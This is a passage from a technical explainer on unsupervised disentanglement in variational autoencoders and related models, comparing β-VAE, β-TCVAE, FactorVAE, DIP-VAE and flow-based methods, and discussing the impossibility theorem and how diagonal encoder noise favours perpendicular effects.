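β-VAE scored lower on a second test in the 2017 paper, in which a linear classifier had to predict each factor's value from the code, such as which of 32 horizontal positions a shape occupied. β-VAE had the best average over the five factors, but that average was only 43.0%, just ahead of principal component analysis at 41.3%. For horizontal position, principal component analysis did better, by 61% to 52%. A linear classifier struggles to pick out 32 narrow ranges along one unit, so a low figure does not mean the information is missing. Still, a score near 100% on the first test shows only that the classifier can tell the factors apart, and a user who wants their values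 may need a more flexible way to read the units.

The result also depends on how finely the training images sample each factor. The score fell when Higgins and colleagues thinned the dataset so that neighbouring positions, sizes and angles were further apart. Having fewer images does not fully explain the drop, because training still worked on a subset about 55% as large that kept the fine steps.

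### Chairs, faces and photographs

Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for rendered chairs, 20 for rendered 3D faces and 250 for the CelebA photographs. These values can't be compared directly, because the decoder output a Gaussian distribution over pixel values for CelebA and a Bernoulli distribution, which gives each pixel a probability of being white, for the other datasets. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed noise variance, doubling β has the same effect on the trade-off as doubling that variance. Fil and colleagues conclude that β-VAE with such a decoder is an ordinary VAE with a different noise setting, so a better result from it can't show that it is a better class of model.

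The evidence on these three datasets comes from traversals. On chairs, a single β-VAE had units for viewing angle, width and leg style, whereas InfoGAN needed separate set-ups for angle and width and did not find leg style. Higgins and colleagues could change the leg-style unit to put an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination absent from the dataset. The plain VAE mixed width with both angle and leg style.

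On the rendered faces, every method separated lighting and vertical angle, and β-VAE covered a wider range of horizontal angles than the others. On CelebA, β-VAE had units for head angle, emotion and hair style, as InfoGAN did. It also had units for skin colour and image saturation, and the one that blended age and sex. The plain VAE's unit for head angle also changed emotion and sex. β-VAE did not separate sunglasses cleanly, and InfoGAN did better.

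### Choosing β

If some images have labels for some of the factors, a researcher can train models at several values of β, compute the fixed-factor score for each and keep the best. Without labels, Higgins and colleagues recommend inspecting the traversals and choosing the β at which each unit seems to change one thing. The two methods picked similar values on the 2D shapes, which is reassuring, but the factors in that dataset are obvious to the eye. On photographs, someone who selects for clean traversals favours factors they already recognise, so human judgement influences the choice of β even though training used no labels.

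Reconstruction quality can't replace either method, because the sharpest reconstructions often came from codes that mixed factors. Higgins and colleagues suggest that this is one reason researchers had overlooked VAEs' ability to separate factors.

Separation rises and then falls as β increases, and models with more latent units need a higher β. In 2026, Vu and colleagues trained models with ten seeds at each of eight β values from 1 to 256, on dSprites, 3D Shapes and a set of photographs of a robot arm. Two common separation scores peaked at intermediate values on all three datasets. The best value can also be below 1, as Fil and colleagues found on a rendered version of the robot-arm data, where they got their best scores at β = 0.1. They suspect that harder images produce a larger reconstruction error, which changes the balance between the two terms.

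### When β is too high

At a high β, the code can hold less information than the factors contain. Suppose the penalty leaves room for only one more unit, but size and brightness both still matter. Larger shapes and brighter shapes both add light to the picture, so a unit that records a blend of the two can reduce the error more than a unit for either alone. According to Higgins and colleagues, separation gets worse again at the highest values of β because a code with too little capacity has to combine several factors. Such a code can also lose factors altogether, especially those that change only a few pixels.

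The decoder's images become blurred for a related reason. Kalinin shows that, with squared error, the best decoder returns the average of all the images that could have produced a given code, weighted by how likely each one is. A high β pushes the codes of different images closer together relative to their noise, so more images could have produced each code, and their average is blurrier.

Fil and colleagues measured the loss of image quality on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using the Fréchet Inception Distance. This metric compares the internal features that an image classifier computes for real and generated pictures, and a lower score is better. The score rose from 171 at β = 1 to 221 at β = 4 and 267 at β = 10. A GAN of similar age scores about 29, so the pictures were poor at all three values of β.

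### Raising the capacity during training

Burgess and colleagues tried to keep the factors separate without blurring the images, and did this by letting the code hold more information as training went on. To find out which factors a model would record at a given capacity, they first used a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites, added a learned amount of noise to each and drew the image from the result. Below about 5 nats it recorded only the two position coordinates, and the reconstructions were smudges in the right place. Size began to enter at around 6 nats. The shapes were recognisable at 15.4 nats and correctly rotated at 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape even a few pixels off target causes a large error in the image. Since the model received the factors already separated, the experiment shows the order in which they become worth recording, but not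 that a VAE would separate them.

They then trained a VAE with a target capacity $C$ for its KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \gamma\,\Big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\Big| .$$

The weight $\gamma$ was 1,000, large enough to keep the KL divergence close to $C$ throughout training. On dSprites, $C$ rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and on CelebA it rose to 50. Early in training, $C$ is so low that the model can encode only the factors that most improve reconstruction, and it gives them their own units. As $C$ rises, the model can encode more factors in units it has not yet used. This is close to the constrained problem that β-VAE started from, with $C$ in place of $\varepsilon$, so the designer now chooses a final capacity and a schedule instead of β.

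Burgess and colleagues trained a model with ten latent units on a coloured version of dSprites. Five units separately encoded vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three encoded colour, and two were idle. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The separation was also judged by eye, from traversals, without a score. On the chairs, the pictures were also sharp, and each unit changed one or a few recognisable features, such as viewing angle, size, or the style of the legs and back. Burgess and colleagues wrote that it is unclear exactly what the separate units should correspond to for this dataset.

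## Penalising dependence between latent units directly

β-VAE puts a single price on the whole KL penalty, but only part of that penalty concerns dependence between latent units. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, separated the parts. Write $q(z)$ for the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and $q(z_j)$ for the distribution of unit $j$ on its own. The ratio inside the KL divergence is then a product of three ratios:

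$$\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}\cdot\frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)} .$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over images and their codes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between images and codes. The second is the *total correlation*, which is zero only when the units are independent. The third measures how far each unit's distribution is from its own prior, summed over units because they are independent under the prior. β-VAE multiplies all three by β.

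### Why raising β also discards information

The unit considered earlier has noise $\sigma = 0.1$ and means with a variance of 0.99. If the means follow a bell curve, the unit's overall distribution matches the standard normal prior exactly, so its part of the third term is zero. If the unit is also independent of the others, it adds nothing to the total correlation. Its whole penalty of 2.30 nats is then mutual information. Raising β from 1 to 4 raises the penalty to 9.2 nats, although the unit is already as independent as it can be. The encoder can reduce that penalty only by making the unit noisier, which discards information about the image.

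Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that the extra charge on information might be neither necessary nor desirable, since InfoGAN rewards mutual information and still separates factors. They and Chen, Li and colleagues independently proposed keeping the ordinary VAE objective and adding a penalty on total correlation alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

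Kim and Mnih's version is FactorVAE, and the other is β-TCVAE. In β-TCVAE, β is the full weight on total correlation. The ordinary VAE already gives that term a weight of 1, so the weight FactorVAE adds is $\gamma = \beta - 1$. The two methods estimate the penalty differently.

### Total correlation between two units

Suppose two units each follow a standard normal distribution, are jointly Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.8. Their total correlation is

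$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.36 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

With only two units, this equals the mutual information between them. Both units match their priors, so the per-unit KL is zero.

Rotating the code by 45° makes one unit store $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These units have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and are independent, so the total correlation is zero. Their KL divergences are 0.11 and 0.40 nats, which again add up to 0.51. β-VAE gives the last two terms the same weight, so their combined penalty is the same for both codes, but a penalty on total correlation favours the rotated code.

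Independence does not make the rotated units meaningful, because many different codes can have independent units. Even a code that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. Kim and Mnih therefore compared models at similar reconstruction errors, to rule out codes whose units had become independent by storing less information about the image.

### β-TCVAE: a weighted estimate from each batch

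Calculating $q(z)$ for one code requires averaging the encoder's distributions over every image in the dataset, and dSprites has 737,280. Averaging over a random batch instead does not work because the encoder's noise is small. A code has high density only under the distributions for the image that produced it and a few similar ones, which a random batch will usually not include. When Kim and Mnih tried this with batches of 10,000 images, they got negative estimates of total correlation, which is a KL divergence and so cannot be negative.

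β-TCVAE always includes the image that produced the code. For a batch of $M$ images from a dataset of $N$, with $z_i$ sampled from the code of image $x_i$, the estimated density at $z_i$ is

$$\hat q(z_i) = \frac{q(z_i|x_1) + q(z_i|x_2) + \dots + q(z_i|x_M)}{NM} .$$

The training program averages the logarithm of this estimate over the batch. A similar calculation gives the distribution of each unit separately. The method needs no extra network and no setting besides β. Its estimate of $\log q(z)$ is too low on average. Chen, Li and colleagues used large batches to offset this, though smaller ones also worked. A second estimator, unbiased for $q(z)$ but not for its logarithm, performed about the same.

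On dSprites and rendered faces, β-TCVAE had a higher median separation score than β-VAE. The best runs on dSprites were close, at 0.53 for β-TCVAE and 0.50 for β-VAE, where 1 is perfect. β-TCVAE therefore mainly improved the chance of a good run, though the lower half of its runs could still score poorly. On chairs, β-TCVAE also learned units for the chair's material and for the rotation of a swivel chair's legs, which Chen, Li and colleagues did not get from β-VAE. They suggest that such subtle properties need more information in the code. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, so the ordinary VAE's weight of 1 seems low enough.

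The penalty has a more basic problem when the real factors are dependent. If size and brightness have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, a code that records each one faithfully has a positive total correlation, so training pushes the model away from it. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this on faces that varied only in pose, using four ways of sampling the two angles. In the uneven samples, the most common pose was up to four times as likely as the rarest. β-TCVAE could still separate the angles in every case, and did so more often than β-VAE or InfoGAN. However, it succeeded less often when the sampling was uneven.

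### FactorVAE: a discriminator on shuffled codes

FactorVAE avoids calculating $q(z)$ by training a discriminator to tell real codes from shuffled ones. To shuffle a batch, the training program permutes the values of each unit separately across the images. Suppose a large, bright shape has the code (2, 2) and a small, dark one has (−2, −2). Shuffling can turn these into (2, −2) and (−2, 2). This preserves each unit's distribution but removes any dependence between units, so the shuffled codes are approximately samples from $\prod_j q(z_j)$.

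If $D(z)$ is the discriminator's probability that a code is unshuffled, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\ln\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}\right].$$

When the units are independent, the best discriminator always outputs ½ and the estimate is zero. An output of 0.625 contributes $\ln(0.625/0.375) \approx 0.51$ nats. Each training step updates the VAE to lower this estimate along with its other losses, then updates the discriminator on a fresh batch.

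The method requires a second network, the discriminator, with its own learning rate to tune. In the original experiments, this network had six layers of 1,000 units. Training is steadier than in an ordinary GAN because the discriminator compares codes of about ten numbers instead of images with thousands of pixels. Kim and Mnih found batches of 64 large enough.

On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average separation score was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Neither method reliably captured the kind of shape. On 3D Shapes, the two methods' best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower.

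The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. It still gave a useful training signal, since the true value fell during training and fell further with a larger $\gamma$. The underestimate may partly explain why FactorVAE did best at $\gamma = 40$ while Chen, Li and colleagues used β = 6 for what is formally the same objective. Although they gave FactorVAE twice as many training steps and searched weights up to 80, it still scored below β-VAE on dSprites with fully connected networks.

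Xiao and Wang (*Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation*, 2019) attributed part of the difficulty to the KL divergence. Two distributions that do not overlap can have an infinite KL divergence even if the gap between them is tiny, which makes estimates from small batches unreliable. Xiao and Wang replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of codes must move to match the other. A second network estimates this distance from real and shuffled codes, with a limit on how steeply its output can change.

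Their results on dSprites are also an independent comparison of the older methods. The separation score is the one Kim and Mnih introduced.

| Method | Separation score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.607 | 45.5 |
| FactorVAE | 0.738 | 22.6 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.755 | 27.2 |
| VAE with Wasserstein penalty | 0.685 | 13.8 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE beat β-VAE on both measures here. The Wasserstein penalty gave much sharper reconstructions but less separation than either. The order changes with the dataset, though. On 3D Shapes, the Wasserstein version scored highest at 0.988, followed by β-VAE at 0.968, FactorVAE at 0.957 and β-TCVAE at 0.939.

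### DIP-VAE: a penalty on covariance

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used a simpler substitute for total correlation. Their method, DIP-VAE, estimates the covariance matrix $C$ of the codes from each batch and pushes it towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The objective subtracts two penalties from the ordinary VAE's evidence lower bound (ELBO):

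$$\text{ELBO} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i (C_{ii}-1)^2 .$$

For the two units with a correlation of 0.8, the first sum is $2 \times 0.64 = 1.28$. Training could reduce that sum just by scaling down the units' values, which the second penalty discourages.

DIP-VAE-I calculates $C$ from the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II calculates it from the noisy codes. The noise is independent across units, so it changes only the diagonal of $C$. Because DIP-VAE-I leaves out this noise, it pushes the variance of every unit's mean towards 1, which keeps all the units active. On dSprites, with ten units and five factors, this tends to spread one factor over several units. DIP-VAE-II lets a unit reach the same total variance with noise alone, so spare units can stay inactive.

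DIP-VAE takes little computation because it needs no discriminator and no estimate of $q(z)$, but it has two weights to set. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses DIP-VAE-II as a benchmark and sets both weights separately for each dataset, with $\lambda_{od}$ ranging from 0.01 for football statistics to 5 for gene-expression data.

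DIP-VAE's measured gain over β-VAE was mainly in reconstruction. On dSprites, DIP-VAE-I scored 98.7% on β-VAE's fixed-factor test with a reconstruction error of 0.0018 per pixel, while β-VAE with β = 60 scored 95.7% with an error of 0.0113. But when Kumar and colleagues compared the traversals, β-VAE's units looked better separated, even though its shapes were hazy blobs. DIP-VAE-II gave a better compromise between separation and reconstruction on this dataset. On the CelebA photographs, which vary in many more ways, DIP-VAE-I did better. It nearly matched β-VAE's best result on a second separation score, with a reconstruction error of 0.090 compared with β-VAE's 0.157.

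Covariance measures only linear dependence. In the opening experiment, two units encoded rotation roughly as the sine and cosine of the angle. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, the sine and cosine have zero covariance, even though knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. A penalty on total correlation discourages this dependence, but DIP-VAE's covariance penalty does not.

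Either behaviour may be right, depending on whether a factor is allowed several units. Chen, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE*, proposed a middle course that penalises dependence between groups of units but not within them. With four units in two pairs, the penalty becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,q(z_1,z_2)\,q(z_3,z_4)\big).$$

A sine–cosine pair then adds nothing to the penalty if both units are in the same group. The designer has to choose the group size, and the penalty does nothing to separate two factors that end up in one group.

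### Independent samples, dependent means

During training, the decoder receives noisy samples from the encoder, but afterwards people usually discard the noise and use the means as the code. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues tested whether independence between the latent units in the samples carries over to the means. For each model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted one multivariate Gaussian to the samples and another to the means, and calculated the total correlation of each.

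In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties lowered the total correlation of the samples on every dataset but substantially raised that of the means. In FactorVAE, the total correlation of the means rose less. The fitted bell curve captures only linear dependence, so a high total correlation is good evidence of dependence, but a low one does not prove independence.

Noise can hide dependence between units. Suppose the means of two units have a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2 each, and noise adds 0.8 to each unit's variance. The correlation between the noisy samples is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and their total correlation is 0.013 nats, while the total correlation of the means is still 0.51 nats. A higher β encourages noisier units, so it can lower the penalty without making the means less dependent. Someone who reads size from one mean and brightness from another may find that the two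 rise and fall together.

DIP-VAE-I kept the total correlation of the means low throughout, as expected, because it penalises their covariance directly. DIP-VAE-II kept it low on some datasets, including 3D Shapes, but not on others, including dSprites. Its penalty applies to the noisy codes, so here too noise can mask dependence between the means.

### Restricting the values a unit can take

Other methods restrict the form of the code. Latent quantisation, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits each unit to a small set of learned values. Suppose size and brightness each have five evenly spaced values. Their sum has nine possible values, so a unit limited to five can record either factor exactly but not the sum. Tripod (2024) combines quantisation with a penalty on dependence and a second penalty that discourages one unit from changing another unit's effect on the output.

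*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines quantisation with FactorVAE's penalty. Each unit selects one of $K$ categories, and a discriminator compares real codes with shuffled ones, as in FactorVAE.

### Making the units' effects perpendicular

An independence penalty looks only at the codes. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, instead penalised overlap between the units' effects on the image. Their model is a *normalising flow*, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image, here 2,352 for small CelebA photographs. Let $J_i$ be the direction in which the image changes when unit $i$ increases slightly, and let $J$ be the matrix with these directions as columns. The penalty is

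$$\sum_i \ln\|J_i\| - \ln|\det J| ,$$

which is zero only when all the directions are perpendicular. Two directions of length 1 at an angle of 60° have a penalty of $-\ln(\sin 60°) \approx 0.14$. An ordinary flow can rotate its code without changing how well it fits the data, but such a rotation generally makes the effects overlap, so the penalty favours particular axes.

Galperin and Köthe call the result an entropy-ordered flow, because they rank the units after training by how much the image varies along each one. Calculating every direction would take a lot of computation, so each training step uses one random direction per image. A step then takes 2.5 times as long as it does for an ordinary flow.

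The method mainly improved repeatability. Two runs of it with different seeds shared an average of 121 features, against about 16 for FactorVAE, the best of the tuned VAEs, and none for an ordinary flow. The VAEs could not have matched the flow's total because they had only 32 units each, but they reproduced at most half of those units. Principal component analysis reproduced 653 features, so repeatability alone does not make features meaningful. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, where the true factors are known, the flows were competitive with the VAEs without consistently beating them. The method also works less well on data that fall into separate clusters, such as different digits, because a flow has to stretch one continuous bell curve across the gaps between clusters.

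### Dividing up the motion from noise to image

*Flow matching* trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to an image. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, added an encoder that describes each image by 20 vectors, each meant to hold one factor. These vectors guide the prediction through attention, a mechanism that lets each location in the image draw on the vectors most relevant to it. At every location, the model divides the predicted velocity among the vectors in shares that add up to 1. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of vector $i$ over the whole image, the training loss is

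$$\big\|v - (z_1 - z_0)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\underset{i\neq j}{\text{average}}\left(\frac{\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j}{\|\alpha_i\|\,\|\alpha_j\|}\right)^2 ,$$

where $z_0$ is the noise, $z_1$ is a compressed version of the image from a pretrained network, and $v$ is the predicted velocity. The second term discourages different vectors from controlling the same places. This suits factors such as wall colour and floor colour better than an object's colour and shape, which affect the same pixels.

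On rendered images of the robot arm, the model scored 0.931 on Kim and Mnih's measure, compared with 0.152 for FactorVAE and 0.179 for β-TCVAE. The penalty accounts for less than half of that improvement, since the model still scored 0.804 without it. When Chi and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced attention with a simpler way of feeding in the vectors, the score fell to 0.695. An earlier diffusion model, DyGA, had reached 0.930, though the new model did better on a second separation score, by 0.710 to 0.627. The score on Kim and Mnih's measure also depended on the number of vectors. It was 0.443 with five vectors for the dataset's seven factors, and 0.907 with ten.

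## Why data alone do not fix the factors, and why VAEs often find them

Every method described so far builds in some preference between codes, and it needs one because many different codes fit the same unlabelled images equally well. The earlier code that stored size plus brightness in one unit and size minus brightness in another is an example. If size $s$ and brightness $b$ are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, such a code is a 45° rotation of the pair:

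$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new variable has a variance of $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so $u$ and $v$ are independent, just as size and brightness are. A decoder can undo the rotation and draw the same images with the same probabilities, but raising $u$ by 1 now raises both size and brightness by 0.71. A penalty on total correlation is the same for both codes, and collecting more images doesn't help distinguish them.

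### The impossibility theorem

The problem does not depend on the bell curve. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered any list $z$ of two or more independent factors with a probability density. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

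$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

at almost every point. In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes every entry of the new code.

The proof constructs $f$ in steps. The function $G$ replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. $H$ then replaces each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normals, so an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Undoing the first two steps returns the result to the original distribution:

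$$f = G^{-1}\circ H^{-1}\circ A\circ H\circ G .$$

$G$ and $H$ act on each factor separately, so all the mixing comes from $A$. If $A$ has no zero entries, every output depends on every factor, and there are infinitely many such matrices.

The same construction works for uniform factors. A plain rotation turns a square of uniform codes into a diamond, which an InfoGAN discriminator can detect, but $f$ maps the square onto itself. Suppose a shape has size 0.9 and brightness 0.5, both uniform between 0 and 1. These convert to normal values of 1.28 and 0. The 45° rotation turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If the size rises to 0.95 and the brightness stays the same, both new values rise to 0.88. Over the whole dataset, the new pair still fills the square evenly, so you can't detect the mixing from its distribution.

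Suppose a method recovers size and brightness perfectly. The same images could have been generated with the mixtures as the true factors, in which case the method would return the same code and be wrong. So no method that uses only the images can succeed on all data that independent factors could generate, though it may still succeed on a particular dataset. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires inductive biases in both the model and the data, so that the model favors certain codes and the dataset's true factors match them. They proved the theorem for independent factors and expected a similar result for dependent ones.

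A similar result was already known in independent component analysis. If the data are a linear mixture of independent sources and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are *identifiable*, meaning that the data and these assumptions determine them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee fails when the mixing can be nonlinear. A construction due to Darmois illustrates why. For example, a person's height percentile is independent of their weight percentile among people of the same height, however closely height and weight are related. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair. Independent variables are therefore easy to find, and finding some is little evidence of how the data were generated. The 2019 theorem adds an explicit way to construct two codes in which every variable of one depends on every variable of the other.

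### How the encoder's noise picks out a direction

In a VAE with a standard normal prior, rotation leaves the prior unchanged, but the encoder breaks the tie by adding noise to each unit separately. This noise has a *diagonal* covariance matrix. Researchers usually chose this form because it is easy to compute, hence the "by accident" in the title of *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

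That paper works through a decoder that draws three pixels from two units. Raising the first unit by 1 changes the pixels by 4, −3 and 5, and raising the second changes them by 1, 1 and −1. If the units have noise variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the noise adds an average squared error of

$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_1^2 + (1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_2^2 = 50\,\sigma_1^2 + 3\,\sigma_2^2 .$$

For precise units, a given KL penalty fixes the product $P = \sigma_1\sigma_2$, but training can still change how the precision is divided between them. The error is lowest when the first unit is more precise, at $2\sqrt{50\times 3}\,P \approx 24.5P$. Without noise, rotating the code by 45° and having the decoder undo the rotation would leave the images unchanged, but with noise the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error more than doubles, to $52.4P$.

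The lowest error is proportional to the product of the lengths of the two units' effects on the image. Rotating the code does not change the area of the parallelogram these effects span, and for a given area the product is smallest when the effects are perpendicular. In the example they were already nearly perpendicular, so the best rotation would reduce the error only slightly further, to 23.2$P$. In a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies around each point to the columns of the *Jacobian*, the matrix that lists how the image changes when each unit increases slightly. The entropy-ordered flow described earlier penalises overlap between these columns explicitly, while a VAE does so as a side effect of its noise.

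This pressure does not determine the axes when two perpendicular effects are equally strong, because any rotation of the pair is also perpendicular and gives the same loss. For example, moving a round dot sideways changes the picture as much as moving it up, so the noise alone does not favor horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* tested the explanation by comparing an ordinary β-VAE with one whose encoder could correlate the noise between units, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, allowing correlated noise lowered the separation score from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no noise. The units' effects on the decoder's output also became almost as far from perpendicular as in a random decoder.

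### From an approximation to an exact condition

The original proof uses a simplified loss. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, analysed nonlinear VAEs whose encoder noise is close to zero. In that limit the decoder nearly inverts the encoder, so the perpendicular structure that the noise imposes on the encoder carries over to the decoder. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, reports discrepancies in that analysis and starts instead from an exact identity. For a decoder $d$ with Gaussian pixel noise of variance $\tau^2$, the best noise covariance $\Sigma$ for an image $x$ satisfies

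$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[J^\top J - (x-d(z))^\top \mathsf{H}\big].$$

$J^\top J$ contains the dot products between the units' effects, so it is diagonal when those effects are perpendicular. $\mathsf{H}$ contains the decoder's second derivatives. If the encoder can only use a diagonal $\Sigma$, training favours decoders for which the average in brackets is also close to diagonal.

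Allen defines disentanglement as a split of the decoder's output distribution into independent one-dimensional factors, one for each unit. He proves that this happens exactly when the units' effects are perpendicular and the strength of each unit's effect does not depend on the values of the others. If the true generating process and the decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same distribution, the units match the true factors up to order and sign, except in certain tied cases.

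The identity may also explain why VAEs are unreliable. It constrains only an average over the noise, applies only in regions where codes fall, and favours the condition on strengths only approximately. A higher β makes the noise wider, so the constraint covers more of the code space and the regions for neighbouring images overlap more. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, with five runs per setting, separation generally rose with β when the noise was diagonal and showed no clear trend when it could be correlated. Starting at β = 1 and reducing it to 0.001 during training gave sharp images and good separation.

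### Adding assumptions until the factors are identifiable

Perpendicular effects alone do not identify the factors. Allen cites a proof of this by Buchholz and colleagues, and Simon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ball on a field. A code could store the ball's position as horizontal and vertical coordinates, or as a distance and an angle from some point. Moving the ball outwards is always perpendicular to moving it around the point, so both codes have perpendicular effects. On a rectangular field, every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, but the largest distances occur only at angles that point towards a corner. Simon and colleagues prefer the code in which all combinations can occur. On a round field, the horizontal and vertical coordinates fail this test, since a ball cannot be at the far right and the far top at once.

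Their 2026 paper turns this into two assumptions about the process that generates the images:

1. Different factors change the image in perpendicular directions at every point. There is also a technical condition on any two candidate models that generate the same images. Converting one model's code into the other's involves a rotation at each point. If this rotation stays constant, to every order, when the factors vary one at a time, it must also stay constant when several vary together.
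2. Each factor has a bounded range, and every combination of values can occur, though some may be rare. Stretching each axis separately can then turn the set of possible codes into a square, a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

Under both assumptions, Simon and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable even if they are statistically dependent. "Up to scale" allows each unit to be stretched unevenly. If the factors are independent, the proof does not need the second assumption, but at most one factor may be Gaussian and the generating process must behave regularly at the extremes of each factor's range. The result ties each unit to a particular property but does not establish what that property is, so the units still have no names.

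The proof compares two models that meet the assumptions and generate the same images. Because each model's units have perpendicular effects, converting one code into the other near any point means stretching the axes, rotating them and stretching them again. With two factors, the conversion must map the square onto itself, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along an edge, the axes can therefore only swap or flip, not rotate partway. The technical condition extends this from a corner to the whole square, so the two codes differ only in the order, direction and stretching of their units. Much of the proof depends on this condition, which is hard to check on a real image collection because it concerns pairs of possible models.

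Simon and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data in which the factors had perpendicular effects and occurred in all combinations. They trained 720 normalising flows, half of them with a penalty on effects that were not perpendicular. Flows without the penalty fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well when the factors were dependent as when they were independent. A flow without the penalty has a factorised prior and the same pressure towards independent units as a VAE, so its failure is evidence that independence is not what makes VAEs separate factors.

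### Replacing the diagonal noise with a flow

They also ran the test in the other direction, by taking the source of perpendicular effects away from a VAE. They kept β-VAE's objective, architecture and training procedure, but replaced the encoder's diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, which can give the noise almost any shape. A more flexible encoder can match the prior better, so if independence were enough, separation should have improved. Instead it fell on both datasets, averaged over ten seeds. On DCI disentanglement, a separation score on which 1 is perfect, the results were:

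| Model | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal noise | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| β-VAE, flow noise | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| FactorVAE, diagonal noise | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| β-TCVAE, diagonal noise | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Four other separation scores also fell on both datasets. β-VAE's results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on 3D Shapes, and a flow changes more about the encoder than its preference for certain axes. But correlated Gaussian noise, a smaller change, led to a similar drop in the earlier experiment, so the case for diagonal noise is fairly strong. Independence still seems to help when the noise is diagonal, since FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise dependence directly, both scored higher than β-VAE.

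### Why this does not refute the theorem

Simon and colleagues write that their result challenges the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but they make assumptions about the generating process, and the 2019 theorem concerns learning without any. Suppose one unit of size moves the image by a distance of 10 and one unit of brightness moves it by 2, in a perpendicular direction. After the 45° rotation, the effects of $u$ and $v$ have a dot product of $(10^2-2^2)/2 = 48$, so they are no longer perpendicular and the first assumption excludes the mixture.

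The images would look the same if $u$ and $v$ were the true factors, so they cannot rule out that possibility. In that case, a method that looks for perpendicular effects would wrongly return size and brightness. Simon and colleagues avoid this difficulty by including perpendicular effects in the definition of a factor, rather than treating them as a fact to check in each dataset. This definition is reasonable, but it gives no guarantee to a user who wants some other set of properties.

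Their results also don't cover every case. If size and brightness are both Gaussian and have equally strong, perpendicular effects, the rotated pair has perpendicular effects too. Neither result applies here, because the one for independent factors allows only one Gaussian factor and the one for dependent factors requires bounded ranges.

### Small changes to the images that undo the separation

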